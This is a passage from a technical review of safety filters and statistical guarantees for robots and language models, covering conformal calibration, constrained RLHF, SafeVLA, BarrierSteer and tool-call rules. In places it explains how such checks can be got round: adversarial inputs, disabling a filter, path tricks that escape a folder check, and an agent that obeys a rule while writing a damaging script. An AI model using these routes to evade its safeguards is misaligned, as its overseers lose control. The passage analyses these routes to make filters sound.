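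### Statistical bounds on what a robot sees

When no worst-case bound is available, engineers can limit how often perception fails. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) do this for a network that draws boxes around obstacles. They use about 400 calibration rooms in which they know where every object is. For each room, they find how much larger the boxes would have to be to enclose every object.

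Dixit and colleagues choose the enlargement using *conformal prediction*. If a new room comes from the same source as the 400 calibration rooms, the enlargement it needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. An enlargement that was enough for a little over 85% of the calibration rooms will therefore be enough for the new room with at least 85% probability. They choose a slightly larger enlargement so that this 85% guarantee holds with 99% confidence over the choice of calibration rooms.

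They also had to avoid the problem that spoiled the Koopman margins. Larger boxes change the robot's route, so it may see the furniture from positions that the calibration missed. Their enlargement therefore has to be sufficient from every sampled position in a room, whichever route the robot takes, and this raised it from 2 cm to 73 cm. The robot does not have to stay that far away for long, because it combines views from several positions and treats space as occupied only if all of them mark it as occupied.

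A real four-legged robot then crossed a room with 30 different arrangements of chairs. It was safe in 90% of them, against a target of 85%, while a version calibrated on the average over positions collided in half. Thirty trials are too few to confirm on their own that the method meets the target. The method also assumes that the obstacles stand still. A statistical assurance that allows failure in 15% of rooms may be acceptable when failure means bumping into a chair, but it is much weaker than a hard guarantee.

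Much lower rates are possible in a narrower task. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) predicts where a person's joints will be from camera images. With conformal calibration, the person was outside the predicted region in 0.016% of cases. Without calibration, when the region came straight from the network's uncertainty estimate, the rate was 0.68%, over 40 times higher. Only this version missed the target of less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

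Another approach treats every measurement as a set of possible states and acts as if the worst one were true. If a camera reading of 40 m could come from any gap between 36 and 43 m, the car behaves as if the gap were 36 m. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this on simulated cruise control in different kinds of weather. The correction prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios where perception errors had led to one. In the other 12, they say, the true state may have been outside the set. The corrected cars took only 2.8% longer on average.

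### Delay

An accurate measurement can still arrive too late. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot's body and surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so a correct target can be out of date before the robot moves.

A filter can compensate for a known delay by using the actions it has already sent to predict the state when its next action will take effect. For the car travelling at 20 m/s with a delay of 0.1 seconds, the filter would subtract 2 m from the gap and start braking 2 m earlier. According to *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026), this requires accurate knowledge of both the delay and the dynamics. If the real delay is 0.2 seconds, the car again brakes 2 m too late and hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. The paper adds a margin for such prediction errors.

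The effect of a delay depends on the machine. In Kushwaha and Biron's tests, a delay of one control step did not affect the safety of the filtered quadrotors. On the two pole-balancing tasks, it caused failures in 93% and 100% of episodes, even when the filter used the accurate physical model. The unfiltered methods did nearly as badly. A pole that is starting to fall must be corrected immediately, and a correction meant for the previous moment can make it fall faster.

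### Falsified sensor input

All the error rates so far are for accidental errors. If someone deliberately alters the sensor readings, the errors no longer follow any distribution that engineers could have sampled in advance. An accidental over-reading of 2 m does no harm when the wall is far away, and it may be unlikely to occur just as the car reaches its safety boundary, but an attacker can choose to cause one at that moment.

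Falsified readings affect the methods above differently. A worst-case bound such as the one Dean and colleagues use makes no assumption about where an error comes from, so it also covers a falsified reading if the change is smaller than ε. A statistical assurance does not cover it, because the altered measurement does not come from the same source as the calibration data. A margin based on a network's uncertainty protects the machine only if the network is uncertain about the altered input. Miao and colleagues mention that neural networks are known to be vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to produce a wrong answer. A network can be confident in that answer.

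The filter is also a program, and Kushwaha and Biron note that the onboard hardware running it can be a target. If an attacker can switch the filter off or change its output, the proof about its decisions no longer applies to what the machine does. Protecting the filter requires ordinary computer security, which barrier theory does not replace.

### Other agents

Unlike walls, people and vehicles react, so a filter needs some assumption about what they might do. Suppose the obstacle 40 m ahead is a lorry, and the filter treats it as stationary. If the lorry is rolling towards the car at 2 m/s, the two are closing at 22 m/s. With full braking, they collide at a closing speed of √(22² − 2 × 5 × 40), or about 9.2 m/s, which is slightly worse than the result of losing a fifth of the braking.

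Assuming the worst about every other agent is safe but often impractical. A filter that allowed for any oncoming car to swerve would forbid driving on a two-lane road, where cars pass within a few metres of each other. Designers therefore assume that others behave within certain limits, and the guarantee no longer holds when someone exceeds them. Garg and colleagues describe barriers for agents that do not cooperate as a relatively unexplored area.

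Predictions learned from observed behaviour are less restrictive, but the robot's own behaviour can make them wrong, because people walk differently around a cautious robot than around a bold one. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how a planner calibrated on recorded interactions changes later interactions once it is in use, which undermines the calibration. The proposed method collects new data with the new planner, recalibrates gradually, and repeats these steps until the behaviour settles.

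The filter in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses a network to choose its safety margin during operation. The robot fell slightly short of the specified 99% safety level, which the paper attributes to errors in that network. According to the paper, the method would probably also perform worse if people in deployment behaved differently from those in the data.

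### Testing the whole loop

Checking each assumption separately is difficult when the policy, the margin and the data influence one another. Kushwaha and Biron's alternative, which needs no assumption about the model, is to fix the trained policy and the filter, run them together, and count the unsafe episodes.

The user chooses an acceptable risk, a confidence level and an order in which to try margins. In the main experiments, the acceptable risk was 5% per episode, the confidence level was 95%, and the margins ranged from eight times the calibrated value down to zero. The user tests each margin on 300 new episodes, and the margin passes if at most 8 are unsafe. If the true risk were 5%, an average of 15 episodes in 300 would be unsafe, and 8 or fewer would be unsafe less than 5% of the time.

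The procedure stops at the first margin that fails and returns the last one that passed. Testing several margins would normally make it more likely that one passes by luck, but the fixed order prevents this. The procedure can return a margin that is too risky only if the first such margin in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Of the 80 policies tested, 68 received a certificate. Each of those ran for another 200 episodes, and none was unsafe in more than 4% of them. The test can reject acceptable policies. A policy with a true risk of 3% averages 9 unsafe episodes in 300, so it fails more often than it passes.

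On the quadrotors and the pole tasks, the SAC policies passed with the filter on and a margin of zero. On Walker, 80% of episodes were unsafe with the margin used in training. A margin two to four times larger reduced this to 0.1%, but the average return fell from 2,546 to 318 because the robot stayed safe mainly by moving slowly. Of 120 policies trained without a filter, 78 passed as they were and 114 passed after Kushwaha and Biron added the filter.

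The results on the pole tasks depended on the order of the margins. The largest margin, tested first, made the barriers incompatible, so every policy failed and the procedure stopped. Kushwaha and Biron then chose a second order and ran new episodes, and all 20 policies passed. Because they chose the second order after seeing the first fail, the chance of a wrong certificate over both stages is up to 10%.

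This test replaces theorems from the first two versions of the study. Those theorems assumed that calibration data and later operation were interchangeable, which stops being true when the policy changes. Kushwaha and Biron also withdrew several other claims:

- The filter had eliminated violations in the pole-balancing tasks. A corrected evaluation of the earlier learner found violations on about 14% of steps for one of the two algorithms.
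- The filter had reduced violations in quadrotor path-following by 96.8%. The benchmark had silently started many episodes outside the angle limit, and the path itself required the drone to break its speed limit on 41% of steps.
- The filter gave formal safety at every step with no loss of performance.
- The size of the margin predicted how well the filter would work.

The benchmark error is a practical example of a false assumption about the starting state. About a third of the 2D episodes and two thirds of the 3D episodes started outside the set the policy was supposed to stay in, and the software gave no warning.

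A certificate covers one fixed policy with one fixed filter, so further training or a margin that continues to adapt invalidates it. It also applies only to the starting states and conditions used in the test. Engineers can widen those conditions. When each episode used either the normal drone or a randomly chosen disturbance, including the extra mass and the delay, 19 of 20 quadrotor policies still passed, most of the 3D ones with larger margins. No pole-balancing policy passed, because of the delay.

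The permitted risk is also high for anything dangerous. A 5% risk limit allows one unsafe episode in twenty, and certifying a limit of one in a million would require about three million episodes without a failure. Finally, the certificate depends on what the user counts as unsafe. In these tests, an episode was unsafe only if the policy broke a limit that had a barrier. All five SAC policies for 3D path-following therefore received certificates, although such policies broke the drone's other limits on about an eighth of their steps.

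## The same choice in language models and robots that follow instructions

A chatbot is also a policy, whose input is the conversation so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. To avoid harmful text, developers can train the model until its average harm falls below a set limit, or they can check its output before it reaches the outside world. Researchers have tried both approaches on chatbots and on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language.

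### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that score well. A thorough answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and harmful, and a single score mixes the two. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model* on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model learns to give harmful responses positive numbers and harmless ones negative numbers.

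Dai and colleagues wanted the cost C(y, x) to be at most zero for every prompt x and every response y, which is a hard constraint. They considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning and settled for

E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0,

where the average covers the training prompts and the model's responses to them, and d is a constant that sets how strict the constraint is. A Lagrange multiplier enforces it during training.

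Because costs can be negative, very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 have an average cost of −0.8. With d = 0.5, they meet the constraint even though one response in ten is harmful.

The method still worked well. Dai and colleagues applied it three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. Fixed penalties did worse than the multiplier at all seven weights tested. Because the evaluation set included many prompts designed to cause trouble, the 2.45% rate is little guide to the rate in ordinary use.

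Later work has mostly changed the constraint or the way of solving it. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji et al., 2025) extends the method to models that also take images and reports gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two stricter successors: HC-RLHF, which requires a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs and not only the average. Its own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and acts while the model generates text, as a filter would, but it still trades reward against cost.

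### SafeVLA and its successors

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "find a bed", and outputs a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one with the Lagrangian method in simulated homes, using 150,000 generated indoor scenes. The robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step where it breaks a rule, for example by touching a hot stove. Some violations take several steps, such as bumping into an object that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see. These incur a cost of 1 at the last step.

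The constraint limits the average discounted cost over simulated episodes with different homes, starting positions and instructions. The limit was 20% of FLaRe's cost, where FLaRe is a method that trains the same kind of robot for task success alone.

| Task | FLaRe: success | FLaRe: cost | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost | SafeVLA: cost with new colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82% | 12.4 | 87% | 1.9 | 3.1 |
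| Pick up an object | 91% | 7.1 | 93% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Find and fetch an object | 61% | 43.4 | 64% | 8.1 | 15.3 |

Total cost over the three tasks fell by 84%, and success was slightly higher. (For the fetching task, another table in the paper gives 9.0 instead of 8.1.) In a set of tasks that the robot could not complete, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2 and FLaRe's was 71.7, so SafeVLA was also safer when the robot failed.

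The last column is less reassuring. For finding objects, the budget works out at about 2.3. The trained policy met it in familiar scenes but exceeded it when the colours changed, because the multiplier has no effect after training. Zhang and colleagues also report that SafeVLA eliminated trajectories with a cost above 10. That cannot be true of the fetching task with new colours, where the average cost was 15.3.

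In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) object that SafeVLA constrains only an expectation and gives no signal about whether a particular trajectory can still stay safe. They train a network to estimate the reachability value from camera images. A second model provides the safety margins by rating each frame on such things as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. The policy trains only for reward where the estimated value is high enough, and only to raise that value elsewhere.

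On a small wheeled robot, the share of episodes that reached the goal without any violation rose from 34% with SafeVLA to 54% with ShieldVLA, and the average cost fell from 14.6 to 6.9. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57% over five tasks, but this figure seems to count the cost on one task as zero. Their main results table lists 1.3 for that task, and with that value the reduction is about 47%. Despite its name, ShieldVLA has no shield at run time, and its average cost was above zero on every task.

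*SafeDojo* (2026) also keeps the expected-cost constraint, but takes its costs from a video model that predicts the robot's camera view after a given action.

### Filters on a robot's actions

*VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning leaves safety as a soft objective, and adds a constraint layer to an existing VLA at run time without retraining it. Of the methods here, this is the most similar to the filters for cars and drones. The state is the positions of the robot and the obstacles, the model describes how the robot moves, the failure set is unwanted contact, and the backup can often be to stop.

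Like other camera-based filters, such a layer depends on how well the robot locates obstacles. Tayal and Nambi's comparison includes VisionCBF, which builds a barrier from images. VisionCBF had a lower cost than SafeVLA on all five tasks but succeeded less often on four of them. In one navigation task, its success rate was 24%, compared with 59% for SafeVLA. Its cost was never zero, and it averaged 12.1 on the small wheeled robot, so at least one premise of the hard guarantee must have failed.

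### Text generation as a controlled process

The review *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) treats the language model as the *plant*, the control engineer's word for the system being controlled. An external controller can then regulate the model's output without changing its weights.

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) use the model's *hidden state* as the state of the system. This is the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for the latest token, and it carries information about the whole conversation. They train a small network b on hidden states from safe and unsafe responses, so that b is positive for safe ones. Each response gets a single label, so hidden states from the harmless opening words of a harmful response are also labelled unsafe.

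While the model generates text, the filter evaluates b at each new hidden state. If b is negative, the filter calculates the smallest change that satisfies a CBF condition and substitutes the corrected state before the model continues. The same smooth formula that robot filters use can merge several barriers. The method needs no backup policy because it models the dynamics as ḣ = u, where h here is the hidden state. The filter can therefore move that state in any direction by any amount, as if a car could stop instantly from any speed.

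In tests on four model families and ten kinds of attack, Tran and colleagues report far fewer successful attacks, and corrections 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method. They state that the guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) adds a safety margin to the filter, because an ordinary CBF lets text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold. Here h is the threshold minus a classifier's toxicity score, and the filter uses a function that grows to infinity as h falls to a chosen margin ε. The control input changes the first token's representation, but the classifier reads the last token's, so the input affects h only indirectly, as the brakes affect the car's gap.

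The value of h provably never falls below ε if it starts high enough and some further conditions hold. The proof requires a smooth classifier, and many real classifiers aren't smooth, so the filter may have to use a smooth substitute. If the substitute's score is always within η of the real classifier's score, the real classifier keeps a margin of at least ε − η. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 and an error of at most 0.03, the real score stays at or below 0.43.

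Unlike a working chatbot, the mathematical model treats the passage of text through the network's layers as continuous time and leaves out the random choice of each word. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to this model and the score, not to a deployed language model. Their simulations used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

### "Almost surely safe" responses

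*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) extends Sauté RL to text. The state is the prompt, the tokens so far and the remaining cost budget. The model of the dynamics is exact, because choosing a token adds it to the text. Failure means using up the budget. As in Sauté RL, the guarantee covers only the best policy under an infinite penalty.

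The program InferenceGuard samples several continuations at a time, uses a small network to predict which will stay within budget, and keeps the most promising. If none looks safe, it samples again and avoids the tokens that failed. This search does not compute the best policy. A prewritten refusal could serve as a backup policy if it always fitted the remaining budget.

By the cost model's scores, 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's responses stayed within the budget, as did all responses from Beaver-v3, the final model from Safe RLHF. The test set has 3,400 prompts, so seeing no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.09%. Ji and colleagues have not yet established whether the guarantee holds for prompts written to break it.

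### Rules on tool calls

Many language models also act through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to another program to read a file, run a command or send a message. A filter on these calls can be ordinary software. For example, to enforce the rule "no write outside this folder", the filter works out which file a request refers to before each write, and refuses if that file is outside the folder.

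A check that keeps an agent's writes inside the project folder has to use the file's actual location, because the path "project/../payroll.csv" begins inside the folder and ends outside it, and a link inside the folder can point anywhere on the disk. The check and the write must also happen as one operation, or another process could change the link in between. Every route to the disk has to pass through the check. If the agent can also run shell commands, a check on the "write file" tool is not enough, and the operating system has to enforce the rule.

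When these conditions hold, the constraint is hard whatever the language model proposes. Refusing a call leaves the files unchanged, so the backup always works, and the checker doesn't need to predict anything beyond the next operation. The checker can also enforce rules about order. For example, "After reading a customer record, send nothing outside the company" needs a safety automaton that stores only whether a record has been read, much as the water tank's shield stored how long the valve had been open.

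Such rules are exact because they are narrow. An agent could obey the folder rule and still write a script inside the folder that damages other files when someone runs it. The filter would have enforced the rule correctly, but its failure set would have been incomplete.

| Method | State | Model | Failure set | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarrierSteer | Hidden state | The filter can move the state freely | Where a learned barrier is negative | None |
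| Singh and colleagues | Representations of all tokens | Idealised continuous transformer | Toxicity score above a threshold | None |
| InferenceGuard | Text so far and remaining budget | Exact: add the chosen token | Budget spent, by a learned cost model | None, but it samples again |
| Folder rule | Files and permissions | The operating system's rules | A write outside the folder | Refuse the call |

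### When a learned judge defines failure

A program can check the folder rule directly, but it can't look up whether advice is harmful. Text filters rely on the output of a learned judge instead, so even a perfect filter guarantees only that the judge never classifies the text as harmful.

If 5% of a model's responses are harmful, and the filter withholds the 90% of those that the judge recognises, then 0.5% of the original responses are harmful and still get through. This reduction is useful, but it is statistical and depends on the judge's error rate.

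Searching for a good response can make the errors more frequent. Suppose that, for some prompt, each candidate response independently has a 5% chance of being harmful but accepted by the judge. Among 20 candidates, the chance of at least one such response is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If that response also gets the highest score from the reward model, the search will choose it. A robot's policy can exploit errors in a learned barrier in the same way.

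The judges in these experiments were far from perfect. Dai and colleagues' cost models agreed with the crowdworkers' safety labels on between 85% and 96% of test responses, but the crowdworkers' own agreement rate on safety was only 66.53%. An engineer can check a distance sensor with a tape measure, but there is no comparable instrument for harmful advice. Singh and colleagues' η bounds the difference between two classifiers, not the difference between a classifier and the truth, so it does not help with this problem.

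### The reply from human–AI safety

Bajcsy and Fisac accept that nobody can list every harm in advance, but they still think the safety-filter framework is the right one, mainly because harm often depends on what a person does next. In their example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot suggests microwaving the kernels in a bowl, and the child picks a metal one. A check for toxic language would not flag the conversation. A filter that predicted what the child might do would change the advice to "a microwave-safe bowl", much as a car's safety filter brakes while the wall is still some distance away.

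They therefore describe the conversation as a game. The state is the AI system's internal representation of the situation, including what the person may believe or intend. A virtual opponent chooses the worst response from a set of plausible human responses. The failure set contains every internal state that the system classifies as a possible violation of someone's critical needs. As in model predictive shielding, a monitor lets the system proceed if a fallback policy could still avoid failure afterwards.

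For the failure set, they suggest four sources:

- rules that designers write down for everyone, which they call factory rules;
- common sense, which the system can draw from what it has already learned;
- direct feedback, such as a user's statement that they have a severe allergy;
- needs that the system infers from a person's behaviour over time.

The folder rule belongs to the first group. For the second, Bajcsy and Fisac offer a few conversations in which GPT-4 recognised kitchen hazards, and they call this evidence anecdotal. They argue more broadly that the judge and the model of human behaviour should improve as AI systems do, so a more capable system could also be safer.

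Their theorem has the same form as the one for robots, but it assumes limits on the person's behaviour instead of limits on disturbances. The failure set in the theorem is the one the system infers. If the system doesn't know that metal is dangerous in a microwave, the theorem can hold even when microwaving metal starts a fire.

This proposal would answer the complaint that text filters check words and ignore consequences, but the paper contains no working filter. BarrierSteer and InferenceGuard do not address that complaint, because neither predicts what the reader will do with a response. Bajcsy and Fisac largely accept the objection about depending on a learned judge. They expect that, because learned models are approximate, such systems will be limited to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and they warn that even high confidence leaves room for very rare events with severe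 consequences.
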